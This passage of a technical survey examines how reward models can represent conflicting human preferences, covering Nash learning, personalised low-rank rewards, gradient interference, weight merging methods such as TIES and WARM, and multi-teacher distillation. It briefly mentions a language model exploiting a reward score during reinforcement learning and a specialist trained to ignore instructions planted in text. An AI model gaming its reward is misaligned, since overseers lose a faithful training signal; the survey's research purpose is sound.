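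The margins around a cycle cancel only because each response has a single score. A network that reads both responses together can return 2/3 for each pair in the cycle. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) train such a network in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Another advantage over a score is that the network's output for a pair does not depend on which other responses were in the training data.

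Without scores, there is no highest-scoring response to aim for, so Munos and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half the time. In one of their examples, three types of people have preferences over the responses y1, y2 and y3 that form a cycle. If the first type makes up 32.3% of the population and the other two 33.8% each, y1 has the highest Bradley-Terry score, and a language model that maximises this score writes only y1. If the first type grows to 34.3% and the others shrink to 32.8% each, the language model writes only y2. The equilibrium changes little between the two populations. In the first, it gives y1 and y2 33.8% each and y3 32.3%.

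*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each response a vector, so comparing ten responses with one another takes ten evaluations, instead of the 45 needed by a network that reads two responses at a time. With two-dimensional vectors, the score of a pair is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle between them. Three vectors of length 0.89, spaced 120 degrees apart, give about 0.69, or log 2, for each step of the cycle, which three single scores could not produce.

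Capacity matters for these models. Vectors with 2k dimensions can reproduce any pattern of pairwise preferences among k responses. But *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) shows that vectors with any fixed number of dimensions cannot reproduce some patterns.

But even a model that fits the pooled preferences perfectly gives only one output per pair. For Munos and colleagues' network, that output is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to the other. For the hundred people it is 0.8, whoever is asking, and the equilibrium is to answer A every time. Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium mixes responses only when no single response beats all the others by majority vote. They also prove that, if there are no ties, any such mix contains at least three responses. With only two answers, the equilibrium therefore always picks the majority's choice, even at 51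 to 49. When the equilibrium does mix, it draws responses at random without regard to the user, so a person who strongly prefers one of three evenly mixed responses gets it a third of the time.

### How many opinions fit into a few shared features?

Once the model knows the user, it can store preferences compactly by giving everyone the same features and each person a separate set of weights. The score is then

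r(user, x, y) = w1 φ1(x, y) + w2 φ2(x, y) + … + wd φd(x, y)

where the φs are the d shared features and the ws are the user's weights. This form can represent opposite preferences. If φ1 measures formality, one user can have a weight of +1 and another −1.

The model cannot represent every combination of preferences. Suppose the features are brevity and formality, and users judge three pairs of responses. The responses in the first pair differ only in brevity, and those in the second differ only in formality. In the third pair, one response is both briefer and more formal. If someone prefers the briefer response in the first pair and the more formal one in the second, the model must predict that they prefer the briefer, more formal one in the third. It therefore cannot represent a person who likes each quality but finds the combination curt, or someone who gives the opposite answers on all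 three pairs. It can represent the other six of the eight possible opinion profiles. Adding a third feature that measures curtness lets it represent all eight.

Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the general number. If n contested pairs are in general position, meaning that no pair's feature differences are redundant given a few others, the number of profiles that some choice of weights can produce is

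2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The case of two features is easy to picture. Each user is a point in a plane, each contested pair draws a line through the origin, and users on opposite sides of the line give opposite answers. Three lines cut the plane into six regions. In three dimensions, three planes cut space into eight.

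| Contested pairs | All profiles | 2 features | 3 features | 6 features | 8 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 92 | 764 | 1,004 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 382 | 33,328 | 188,368 |

The limit depends on the variety of opinions, not the number of people. A million users with 40 different profiles between them need no more features than 40 users with one profile each. Most of the million profiles in the last row probably belong to nobody, since people who prefer brevity on one prompt tend to prefer it on others. Training can also fit the features to the profiles that do occur. One feature per group is always enough, because each feature can be that group's own score.

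The theorem also applies to learning a new user's weights. With d features and at most d answers, the model can fit any possible set of answers perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the features describe the person. With 2d answers, it can fit exactly half of the possible sets. Adding features lets the model represent more kinds of people, but it must then ask more questions to learn which kind a new user is.

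### Learned features and new users

Two methods from 2025 learn the features from data. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a pretrained reward model with 4,096 fixed internal features and learns a linear map from these to a small set of basis rewards. It uses cross-validation to choose the number of basis rewards, between 2 and 50. For a new user, it keeps the basis fixed and learns only that user's weights on the basis rewards.

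LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so Cover's number is only an upper limit. With two basis rewards, each user is a point on the line segment between them, and the preference on each pair can flip at most once along that segment. Three contested pairs therefore allow at most four preference profiles instead of six. Three basis rewards allow at most seven profiles, and getting all eight takes at least four basis rewards. The constraint on the weights also means that if every basis reward scores A higher than B, every user's reward does too.

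*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) allows negative weights, so Cover's count applies directly. Its method, PReF, uses eight basis rewards for Attributes, a dataset whose 84 simulated users each have two traits, such as a taste for concise or formal answers. It uses six for PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people from many countries. With 40 answers per new user, using more than six basis rewards helped little on PRISM. This may reflect the simulation as much as people's actual preferences, because PRISM's participants rarely judged the same responses, so the researchers had GPT-4o play the participants to fill in the missing judgements.

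PReF needed few answers from new users. On Attributes, responses selected with its scores beat the starting model's in 77% of comparisons after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. In a test with 28 volunteers, it learned each person's weights from 15 comparisons, and its personalised responses had a 67% win rate against GPT-4o's standard ones (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). PReF had learned its basis rewards from the simulated Attributes users, and those rewards carried over to real people, at least to these graduate students and researchers at Harvard and MIT.

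Bose and colleagues report larger and more direct gains in accuracy, but a later study did not reproduce all of them. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), Lee, Kweon and colleagues reran LoRe with a different underlying model, a 0.6-billion-parameter network that they trained in full. The table gives accuracy on new users.

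| Dataset | Pooled, Bose and colleagues | LoRe, Bose and colleagues | Pooled, Lee and colleagues | LoRe, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 86.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 100 examples per training user | 60.0% | 66.2% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| PRISM | 61.0% | 71.0% | 60.2% | 59.7% |

On PRISM, the dataset with the widest range of real people, LoRe beat a pooled model by ten points in the original experiment but trailed it by half a point in the other study. New users in the original experiment supplied only about four comparisons each, which left little data for estimating their weights. The two studies used different features and different training, and it is unclear from the figures which difference changed the result. It remains unsettled whether LoRe predicts new people's preferences better than a pooled model.

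PersonalLLM is more informative about capacity. Its users are simulated, and each one's preferences are a weighted combination of ten existing reward models, with non-negative weights that sum to one. LoRe assumes exactly this form, so ten basis rewards could in principle represent every user. Yet in the rerun LoRe did worse than the pooled model. Lee and colleagues' own method, which uses the same network and form of score, reached 95.1% accuracy on new users. It estimates a new user's weights with an encoder trained on many other users, instead of fitting them to that person's answers alone. LoRe's lower accuracy therefore came from learning the basis or the weights badly, not from the form of the model.

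Comparisons of size also suggest that a lack of capacity is not the main problem. With 50 basis rewards and PRISM's 643 training users, LoRe has about 237,000 trainable parameters. VPL, a method it was tested against, has about 2.4 million but reached only 58.2% on PRISM's new users. Shenfeld and colleagues found that larger networks produced better basis rewards on PRISM, but the differences between sizes shrank as they added training data. If the smaller networks had lacked the capacity to represent the preferences, more data should have widened those differences.

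### When groups pull shared weights in opposite directions

A network can have enough room for two groups and still learn only one, because both groups' comparisons adjust the same weights. The gradient of a group's loss is the direction in which changing the weights increases that loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Suppose a majority of 80% has gradient g1 and a minority of 20% has gradient g2. A small step of size η on the pooled loss changes the minority's loss by about

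−η × (0.8 g1·g2 + 0.2 |g2|²)

The second term always helps the minority. The first hurts it when the gradients point in conflicting directions, a problem called gradient interference. If the gradients are equally long, the minority's loss rises whenever the cosine of the angle between them is below −0.25. For a group of 5%, the threshold is about −0.05, so even slight conflict is enough to raise the group's loss.

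If the model has no information about the user and the groups give opposite answers to the same comparison, their gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and no training method can satisfy both. With user-specific weights, the conflict can be temporary. For example, if the two responses in a contested pair differ by f on one shared feature, the margin is w1 × f for the majority, who want it to be positive, and w2 × f for the minority, who want it to be negative. Both groups are satisfied when f and w1 are positive and w2 is negative.

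If both weights start at 1 and f starts at 0, the first update of gradient descent with a step size of 1 raises f to 0.3, because the majority outweighs the minority. From then on, the model ranks the responses correctly for the majority. The minority's loss rises from 0.69 to 1.12 over the first four updates, and the model ranks the responses correctly for the minority only after the tenth, when w2 drops below zero. A developer who stopped after nine updates would see a model that was wrong for the entire minority, although one more update would have made it right for both groups. If the model allowed only non-negative weights, w2 would get stuck at zero, further training would not help, and the developer would have to add a second feature.

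With two groups of equal size, training from the same starting point makes no progress, because the groups' pulls on f cancel and the weights do not move while f is zero. Shenfeld and colleagues describe a related problem in PReF, where features and weights multiply each other and training can settle on uninformative user weights. They begin with a matrix factorisation of the table of users' choices, so that users with different tastes start with different weights. When they replaced this with a random start and left the network, the number of features and the data unchanged, results varied much more between runs, especially for new users. The variation shows that training can miss good solutions that a model of the same size can reach. The researchers did not report results by group, so it doesn't show how much of the problem was interference between groups.

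A developer can distinguish a training failure from a lack of capacity by keeping the network fixed and changing only the training. If results improve for the minority without getting worse for anyone else, as with P-RLHF in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the network already had enough capacity. If they improve for the minority only when they get worse for the majority, the network may be too small, or the new procedure may also have missed the better solution. Success with a larger network is harder to interpret because extra weights add capacity but can also reduce the overlap between the groups' gradients. Less overlap makes it easier for training to find a solution that the smaller network could also have represented.

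## What happens when the weights of specialised reward models are averaged?

A developer can avoid interference between groups during training by giving each group its own reward model. The developer trains a separate copy of a pretrained reward model on each group's comparisons alone, then averages the copies' weights into a single network. Averaging requires no further training or access to the groups' data, and the merged network is the same size as each copy, so it takes no more compute to run.

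The merged network has the same inputs as each specialist, so unless those inputs identify the user, it still gives a response the same score for every user. Merging can then only change which group's preference the network follows when groups disagree, and how much of what each specialist learned it retains for other comparisons.

### Task vectors and straight lines

Write θ₀ for the weights of the shared base model and θ₁, …, θₖ for the weights of the specialists. Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. A merged model is then

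θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₖτₖ

If the coefficients λ add up to one, the result is a weighted average of the specialists' weights. If every coefficient equals one, the developer adds each specialist's full change to the base.

Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, shows that task vectors approximate gradients under standard assumptions, which connects merging to pooled training. If each specialist takes one gradient descent step from the base model, its task vector is that step, and it points opposite to the gradient of its group's loss. The equal average of these task vectors is the step that pooled training would take if every group supplied the same amount of data. If two groups give opposite answers to the same comparisons, and the base model scores both responses in each comparison equally, the two task vectors are exact opposites and averaging them returns the base model. Real specialists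 take many steps, and the equivalence weakens as they move away from the base model.

A neural network is not linear in its weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. Two networks trained from different random starts may compute similar functions with their neurons in a different order, and averaging then mixes unrelated neurons. Specialists that start from the same pretrained model can usually be averaged without this problem, a property called linear mode connectivity. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) defines the property for several objectives: on every objective, a weighted average of the specialists must score at least as high as the same weighted average of their scores. If one specialist is right on 80% of a group's comparisons and another on 60%, the model halfway between them must be right on at least 70%. Distillation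 uses the specialists' outputs, so it does not need their weights to be connected.

When two groups give opposite answers, a merged model cannot score above the straight line between its specialists' accuracies for both groups, because any score that is the same for everyone gives the groups accuracies that add up to 100%. If each specialist is perfect for its own group, it is always wrong for the other. Connectivity then requires the model with equally averaged weights to reach at least 50% for both groups, which it can do only by reaching exactly 50% for each. When merged models score above the straight line for every group, the improvement must come from comparisons on which the groups don't conflict.

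### What averaging does to margins

For small changes in the weights, it is possible to work out what a merged reward model will prefer. Let m₀ be the base model's margin on one comparison and g the gradient of that margin with respect to the weights. A specialist's margin is then approximately

mᵢ ≈ m₀ + g·τᵢ

If the coefficients add up to one, the merged margin is

m ≈ m₀ + Σ λᵢ g·τᵢ = Σ λᵢ (m₀ + g·τᵢ) ≈ Σ λᵢ mᵢ

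To first order, the merged margin is therefore the weighted average of the specialists' margins. Rame and colleagues make the same argument for network outputs in general. The approximation error grows roughly with the square of the distance between the specialists' weights. There is no error if the specialists share a frozen network and differ only in the final linear layer that produces the score.

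The table applies this to three cases with equal weights. The last column averages the specialists' probabilities instead of their margins. It shows how groups of equal size would split overall if each behaved as its specialist predicts, which is the target of pooled training.

| Specialists' margins | Merged margin | Merged chance of A | Average of the specialists' chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 and −1 | +1 | 73% | 61% |
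| +1, +1 and −3 | −1/3 | 42% | 50.3% |
| +2 and −2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

In the first case, the merged model ranks A higher for everyone and overstates A's support. In the second, two of the three groups prefer A, but B wins because the third specialist's margin is three times as large. A minority with a large enough margin can therefore outvote a majority. In the third, the two responses score about equally, and the small terms that the approximation omits determine which ranks higher.

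A Bradley-Terry margin measures how consistently a group chooses, not how strongly its members feel, so the second case doesn't show that averaging margins captures the strength of feeling that Borda count ignores. If 95% of a group's choices favour a response, the best-fitting margin is 2.94, and if 80% do, it is 1.39. Averaging therefore gives more influence per person to groups whose annotators agree with each other or make fewer mistakes. A near-unanimous group's margins also keep growing during training, so a developer can change the winner by training that group's specialist for longer, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

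Equal weights also ignore the size of the groups. For the hundred people who split 80 to 20, averaging two specialists with margins of +3 and −3 gives a margin of zero, compared with the pooled model's 1.39. The result would still be zero if the minority were one person or forty. Weighting the specialists by group size, at 0.8 and 0.2, gives a margin of 1.8, so the model again picks A for everybody. If the specialists' margins are +a and −b, the merged model picks B once the second specialist's weight exceeds a/(a + b), which is 75% for margins of +3 and −1.

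The average also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Splitting one group into two similar halves, each with its own specialist, raises that group's total weight from a half to two thirds. Paraphrases have a similar effect on Borda count, though there the duplicates are responses rather than specialists.

### When is an average the best single model?

Some conflicts between preferences require a compromise, and averaging the weights of specialised reward models might at least find the best one. Rame and colleagues studied this for language models by fine-tuning one copy for each reward and interpolating between the copies' weights, a method they call rewarded soups. The geometry is the same for reward models if we replace each reward with how well the network predicts one group's choices.

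Their simplest guarantee assumes that each reward is a quadratic function of the weights that falls off equally fast in every direction:

Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖²

Here ηᵢ is the rate at which reward i falls as the weights move away from its specialist. If the developer wants to maximise μ₁R₁ + … + μₖRₖ, the best network is a weighted average of the specialists, with coefficients proportional to μᵢηᵢ. An equal average is best for equally important rewards only if the rates are also equal.

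Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give a counterexample with two weights, x and y, and two rewards:

R₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²
R₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and their average is (2, 0). But R₂ falls four times as fast in the y direction as in the x direction, so the maximum of the average reward is at (2, −0.6), closer to the second specialist in y.

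The average reward is −3.5 at (2, 0) and −2.6 at the true maximum. Changing the coefficients closes much of this gap. Merging about 29% of the first specialist with 71% of the second gives the point (2.43, −0.43), where the average reward is −2.86. This kind of merge can't close the rest of the gap because it applies the same coefficient to both weights, and the best solution needs a different one for each. Rame and colleagues also bound the remaining gap. Suppose both specialists lose the same amount when evaluated on the other's reward, the two rewards matter equally, and their curvatures differ by at most a factor of two in any direction. The best merge then falls short of the maximum by at most 3% of that amount. If the curvatures differ by up to a factor of ten, the bound is 17%.

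Xie and colleagues propose training the networks on mixtures of the rewards before merging them. In the example, one network is trained on 40% R₁ and 60% R₂ and the other on the reverse. Their equal average is (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best compromise. The networks are closer together before merging, so the straight line between them stays closer to the best compromises. A developer who does this with reward models loses some of the separation between groups that the specialists were trained to provide.

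Even an optimal compromise may leave every group with a large loss. At (2, −0.6), R₁ is −3.56 and R₂ is −1.64, while each specialist scores zero on its own reward. "Optimal" here means only that no other network has a higher weighted sum of the rewards.

Rame and colleagues' experiments mostly involve compatible rewards. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model, to summarise news articles, with one reward model that judged completeness and another that judged faithfulness to the article. They compared the soups with networks trained directly on mixtures of the two rewards, measuring how far each set of trade-offs fell short of an ideal point, so lower scores are better. The directly trained networks did better on news, scoring 0.340 against the soups' 0.367. On Reddit posts, the soups did slightly better, scoring 1.176 against 1.186. In several other text experiments, the reward models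 all judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in architecture and training.

Averaged models did worse when the rewards diverged. In image captioning, where the rewards were automatic measures of caption quality, optimising one of them, METEOR, lowered the scores on the others, and training directly on a mixture that included METEOR worked better than averaging. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that averaging would probably do even worse on fully antagonistic rewards. The specialised models would end up further apart, which could break the connectivity between them, and the curvatures of their rewards would differ more.

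### One sign per parameter

When two specialists change the same parameter in opposite directions, plain averaging makes the changes cancel. TIES, a widely used merging method, tries to prevent this. It first keeps only the largest entries of each task vector, typically the top 20%, and sets the rest to zero. For each parameter, it then adds up the positive changes and the negative changes separately and picks the sign with the larger total. Finally, it averages only the changes that have this sign.

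Suppose three specialists change one parameter by +0.6, +0.5 and −0.9. The positive changes add up to 1.1, which outweighs 0.9, so TIES uses the positive sign and sets the change to the average of the two positive values, +0.55. A plain average of all three would be +0.07. If the third change were −1.2, TIES would use the negative sign and set the change to −1.2, although two of the three specialists moved the parameter the other way.

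TIES works well when the conflicting changes are accidental by-products of training on different tasks. When they encode opposite preferences, it keeps one side's change to each parameter instead of a compromise. In an extreme case where the second specialist's task vector is −0.9 times the first's, a plain average is very close to the base model, whereas TIES picks the first specialist's sign for every parameter and returns only that specialist's trimmed changes. Real specialists also learn things in common, so their task vectors would not be exact opposites, and TIES might pick each one's sign for some parameters. But a parameter has no fixed meaning by itself, so a group whose sign is picked for half of the parameters need not keep half of its preferences.

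In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, R and P (2026) compared TIES with other ways of combining specialists. Their base model, Laya, answers multiple-choice questions about a text. They trained a plain version and four specialists, one each for coping with misleading option names, sorting requests sent to a personnel department, ignoring instructions planted in the text, and handling long inputs. The table gives the share of the specialists' gains over the plain version that each combination kept. This is calculated like the recovered share, but with the plain version in place of a pooled model. Brackets show 95% intervals.

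| Combination | Gain kept | Change in general accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four specialists | 52% (38 to 64) | +1.7 points |
| Sum of the four full task vectors | 42% (3 to 63) | −9.0 points |
| TIES | 64% (50 to 76) | +1.5 points |
| One model trained on all the data, two runs | 120% and 116% | +0.3 and +0.9 points |

Averaging the specialists' weights lost about half of what they had learned. The jointly trained models show that the four skills are compatible and that a network of this size can hold them all, but averaging did not produce weights that do so. Khan and colleagues also combined the specialists' predictions without changing their weights. This kept between 26% and 54% of the gains, depending on the method, so much of the loss comes from averaging itself and would remain even if the network were perfectly linear.

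TIES did better than plain averaging here, but it was helped by how often the specialists agreed. The large entries of their task vectors had the same sign 88% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Specialists trained on groups with opposed preferences would probably agree less often. The jointly trained models would also lose their lead on contested comparisons, because joint training without user information gives the pooled score.

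### The midpoint takes sides

A merged model's margin lies between those of its specialists, but its choices usually don't, because there is often no intermediate choice. For example, Khan and colleagues trained four versions of the plain model that differed only in random details of training, such as the order of the examples. Pairs of these versions disagreed on 9.5% of test decisions on average, and the midpoint between two versions differed from each on 5.2%.

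If the midpoint always matched at least one endpoint, its differences from the two endpoints would add up to 9.5 percentage points, but they add up to 10.4. The midpoint therefore gave an answer that neither endpoint gave on at most about 0.9% of decisions, and it matched one endpoint in at least nine out of ten cases where the two disagreed. A reward model comparing only two responses must favour one of them unless the margin is exactly zero.

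The midpoint here differed from both endpoints equally often, presumably because models trained by the same recipe are about equally confident, but specialists may differ in confidence. Khan and colleagues also tested the midpoint between the plain model and each specialist. It kept 83% of the specialist's gain in sorting personnel requests, 77% for misleading option names and 75% for long inputs, but only 33% for planted instructions. If averaging the weights roughly averages the margins, the midpoint keeps a specialist's correction when the specialist is more confident in the right answer than the plain model is in the wrong one. For planted instructions, this was apparently true in only about a third of cases. An equal merge of two groups' specialists could be just as uneven, matching one group's preferences in far more of the contested comparisons than the other's.

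### Averaging as a filter for noise

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), the first work to average reward models, aimed to make the reward score harder for a language model to exploit during reinforcement learning, rather than to represent conflicting preferences. It averaged the weights of several reward models trained on the same comparisons of summaries, with different settings and the data in different orders. A language model trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model, as judged by the larger language model that had also produced the training labels.

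To test robustness to labelling errors, Ramé and colleagues swapped a random 25% of the training labels and compared averaging two reward models' weights with averaging their scores. The weight average memorised fewer of the swapped labels. It was slightly less accurate on the correct training labels but generalised better to summaries from other language models.

The explanation uses a simplified two-layer network. The first layer detects features of the input, and the second gives each feature a weight. Suppose that each training run learns a given feature with probability p. If we average the scores of many runs, the feature contributes in proportion to p. If we average the weights, the detector and the weight attached to it both have an average strength of p, so the contribution is proportional to p². A feature that 90% of runs learn then keeps 81% of its effect, while one that 10% of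 runs learn keeps 1%. In a network with L layers, the exponent is L.

The same mechanism could suppress rare preferences, although this is an inference from the toy model that WARM did not test. Its reward models all learned from the same data, and the random swaps in that data followed no pattern. A minority's choices do follow a pattern, so a consistent minority preference might be learned in every run and survive. The risk is greater when the merged models are specialists for different groups, because a feature that matters to one group may appear in only one model. With five specialists, such a feature would keep 1/25 of its effect in the two-layer network, rather than the 1/5 predicted by averaging margins. The two calculations agree if the base model can already detect the feature and the specialist only has to change its weight. This suggests that merging most weakens preferences that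 depend on features the base model can't already detect.

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, found a similar pattern for facts. They trained 639 small updates to a language model, each correcting its answer to one question. They then merged each update repeatedly with random selections of the others and recorded how often the correct answer survived. It survived more often when the base model had already given it a probability close to that of its first choice. In a second experiment, with updates for 81 language tasks, merging reduced performance less on tasks that the base model already did fairly well. The size of an update poorly predicted whether it would survive, except that the task updates that survived worst were unusually large.

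In Rahamim and colleagues' experiment on facts, the most robust updates survived equally well whatever they were merged with. This probably would not hold for opposed preferences. The facts concerned different questions, so no update contradicted another, and the result provides little evidence about merging updates that conflict.

Developers can give more weight to specialists whose abilities are easily lost in merging. Rahamim and colleagues set the weights according to the base model's performance and preserved more of the weak tasks, with little or no loss on the strong ones. *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting* (2026) instead measures which abilities the merged model has lost and gives more weight to the tasks with the largest losses. Reweighting can help one task without hurting another when the skills are compatible. But when two groups disagree about a comparison,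 moving weight to the losing group reduces the other's margin, and a rule that aims to equalise their losses drives the merged margin towards zero.

### Experiments on groups of people

No published experiment appears to have merged reward models trained on people with opposed preferences and reported the accuracy for each group. Such an experiment would train the specialists from one base model, test them on the same contested comparisons, and vary the merging coefficients. The closest studies cover groups whose data differ but do not conflict, or other kinds of merges.

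Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues merged hate-speech classifiers. They divided 6,898 short texts into subgroups by gender or race, fine-tuned a copy of LLaMA-2-7B on each subgroup, and added the task vectors with a common coefficient. They measured fairness by how much subgroups differed in how often the model flagged texts and how often it made errors. Compared with fine-tuning one model on all the texts, merging improved fairness for five of the seven gender subgroups and three of the eight racial subgroups, with similar accuracy.

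In a second test, they added a single subgroup's task vector to the model trained on everything. The vector for women raised accuracy on texts in the trans women subgroup, but fairness for men tended to worsen as the coefficient grew. The vector for Native Americans left accuracy stable while the gaps widened. A change learned from one group's data therefore affects other groups in ways that can't be predicted from the group's name. The study does not show how merging handles disagreement, though, because each text had one correct label regardless of subgroup. Its theoretical guarantee also assumes that an equal merge has no gap in flagging rates between groups, and there is no reason to expect this when preferences conflict.

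Differences between speakers don't create conflicting preferences in speech recognition, because people who pronounce a sentence differently still want the same transcript. *INTERCORRECT* (Bravo-Bravo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted a speech recogniser to 18 overlapping subgroups defined by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic background and first language. It trained only the small linear component that connects the speech encoder to the language model, then merged the 18 versions. The share of words transcribed wrongly fell from 7.38% to between 6.38% and 6.77%, depending on the merging method. Further corrections for selected combinations of subgroups reduced it to 5.13%.

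In that best result, the gap between the best-served and worst-served subgroups widened for age and socioeconomic background, even though average errors fell in every category. The comparison also lacks a pooled model that received the same amount of extra training, so some of the improvement may come from that training rather than from merging.

A merge in image scoring failed more clearly. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that judge how well a generated picture fits its description. Training on human preferences made these models better at predicting which picture people like but worse at counting objects or telling which one is on the left. One such model, HPSv3, was 10 points more accurate than its base model at predicting preferences but 13 points less accurate on a set of visual tests. To recover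 the lost ability, Su and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on preferences and averaged its weights with those of its base model.

Accuracy on preferences stayed above the straight line between the two models' scores, as linear mode connectivity predicts, although no mixture beat the fully fine-tuned model. Visual understanding fell below the line, and fell furthest when the fine-tuned model had a small share. The merge combined a model with its own starting point, so it does not show what would happen if reward models specialised for two groups were merged, but it does show that connectivity can hold on one measure and fail on another in the same merge. A developer who tests a merged reward model only on the majority's comparisons could therefore miss a collapse in accuracy on the minority's.

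### One merge for everyone or weights for each user

All of these results concern a fixed merge, in which the developer chooses the coefficients once and discards the specialists. Rame and colleagues intended the developer to keep the specialists and choose the coefficients after training to suit a particular user. If the specialists' margins are +3 and −1, a merge of 10% of the first and 90% of the second has a margin of −0.6, so the model ranks B first for a user with those coefficients and can still rank A first for others. Information about the user enters through the coefficients instead of the network's input.

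To first order, every user's score is then a weighted average of the specialists' scores, the same form as LoRe's mixtures of basis rewards. As with LoRe, no user's model can prefer B to A if all the specialists prefer A. The developer also has to store every specialist and learn each user's coefficients.

*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) estimates the coefficients from feedback. It uses 500 pieces of feedback to infer how much each of 29 rewards matters to a simulated persona. To check the inferred weights, the study used them to train a new language model for each of two personas. Each persona's simulated judge preferred its own model to the other persona's in at least 98% of the comparisons with a clear winner. Against a merge with coefficients chosen for the same persona, the newly trained models won 59% and 49%, and neither figure was clearly different from 50%. Merging can apparently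 do about as well as training a new model once the developer knows what a user wants. However, these were language models that write summaries, and it is untested whether reward models would behave the same way.

Chen and Kwok (2024), in *Pareto Merging*, propose a design between the fixed merge and the full set of specialists. They keep one merged network that is the same for everyone and add a small component that depends on the user:

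θ(γ) = θ₀ + Σ λₖτₖ + Σ γₖMₖ

The numbers γₖ represent how much the user cares about each objective. The matrices Mₖ are compressed and share most of their parameters, so they add only about 0.5% to the size of an image classifier. With two specialists, this design stores 114.0 million parameters after merging, compared with 226.7 million for rewarded soups, and the saving grows with the number of specialists.

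Chen and Kwok tested the effect of adding a user-dependent component to merged models on eight image-classification datasets. The separate specialist models averaged 90.5% accuracy, while a single model made by averaging their weights reached 65.8%. AdaMerging, which adjusts the merging coefficients using unlabelled images, reached 80.1%. Adding the user-dependent component to AdaMerging raised accuracy to 84.9% when all eight tasks had equal priority, and to 85.5% when each task was tested with half of the total weight on it. The component helped much less when it had no images to learn from. Added to a simple sum of task vectors, it raised average accuracy from 69.1% to 71.0% when the tested task had priority, and hardly at all when priorities were equal.

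The gain under equal priority shows that part of the benefit comes from the extra training rather than from adapting to the user. The eight tasks were also an easy test of the component, because each had its own output layer and the classifier always received the task's identity. In a reward model for opposed groups, the small matrices would have to reverse the ranking of the same two responses. They can do this whenever they can shift the difference between the two scores by more than the shared merged network's margin. This is easiest where that network scores the responses almost equally and hardest where it favours one specialist's choice by a wide margin.

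## What does one student learn from teachers that disagree?

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of several specialists, its teachers. The student can have a different architecture from its teachers, and training can correct its errors, whereas weight averaging has no training step to correct them. But if two teachers give different answers to the same input, the student cannot reproduce both, and the loss function determines what it learns instead.

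### Two ways to average

Suppose several teachers supervise a student on the same prompt. Teacher k gives response v the probability qₖ(v) and has weight wₖ, where the weights add up to one. The student gives v the probability p(v). The usual loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(a‖b) above, which is the extra loss from predicting b when a is true. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions. The forward version, KL(qₖ‖p), puts the teacher first, and the reverse version, KL(p‖qₖ), puts the student first.

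Let q̄ be the weighted average of the teachers' probabilities. The total forward loss then splits into two parts:

Σ wₖ KL(qₖ‖p) = Σ wₖ KL(qₖ‖q̄) + KL(q̄‖p)

The first part measures how much the teachers disagree, and the student can't change it. The second part is zero when p = q̄, so the best student returns the average probabilities. *Clustered KL-barycenter design for policy evaluation* (2025) proves this for equal weights.

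For the reverse loss, collecting the logarithms gives

Σ wₖ KL(p‖qₖ) = KL(p‖g) − log Z, where g(v) = (1/Z) × the product of qₖ(v)^wₖ over all teachers

Z is the number that makes the probabilities in g add up to one. The best student is now g, the normalised geometric mean. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives both results.

If two teachers give response A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the forward loss leads the student to a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The reverse loss averages the teachers' log-odds instead. These are 2.20 and −2.20, and their weighted average is 0.88, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71. Both students rank A first for everybody, so neither keeps the second teacher's preference. Further training cannot reduce the loss below 0.32 (forward) or 0.42 (reverse).

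In a reward model that compares two responses, the log-odds of preferring one equal the margin between their rewards. The reverse loss therefore gives the student the weighted average of the teachers' margins, which is approximately the result of averaging the specialists' model weights. The forward loss gives it the average of their probabilities, which is the target of pooled training. A developer who trains one specialist per group and then distils them all with the forward loss on the same inputs, weighted by group size, ends up with the pooled model, which could have been trained directly. Some methods, such as PAFO, distil the margins themselves, and matching two teachers' margins on the same input by least squares also produces their average.

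The two losses differ most when one teacher is very confident. If the second teacher gives A a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the student's probability for A falls only from 0.66 to 0.63 under the forward loss, but from 0.71 to 0.37 under the reverse loss. The student trained with the reverse loss now ranks B first, although the teacher that favours A has 70% of the weight. *Multimodal Variational Autoencoder* (2024) describes the same effect in models that combine several kinds of input, where the reverse loss pushes the combination away from anything to which one expert gives almost no probability.

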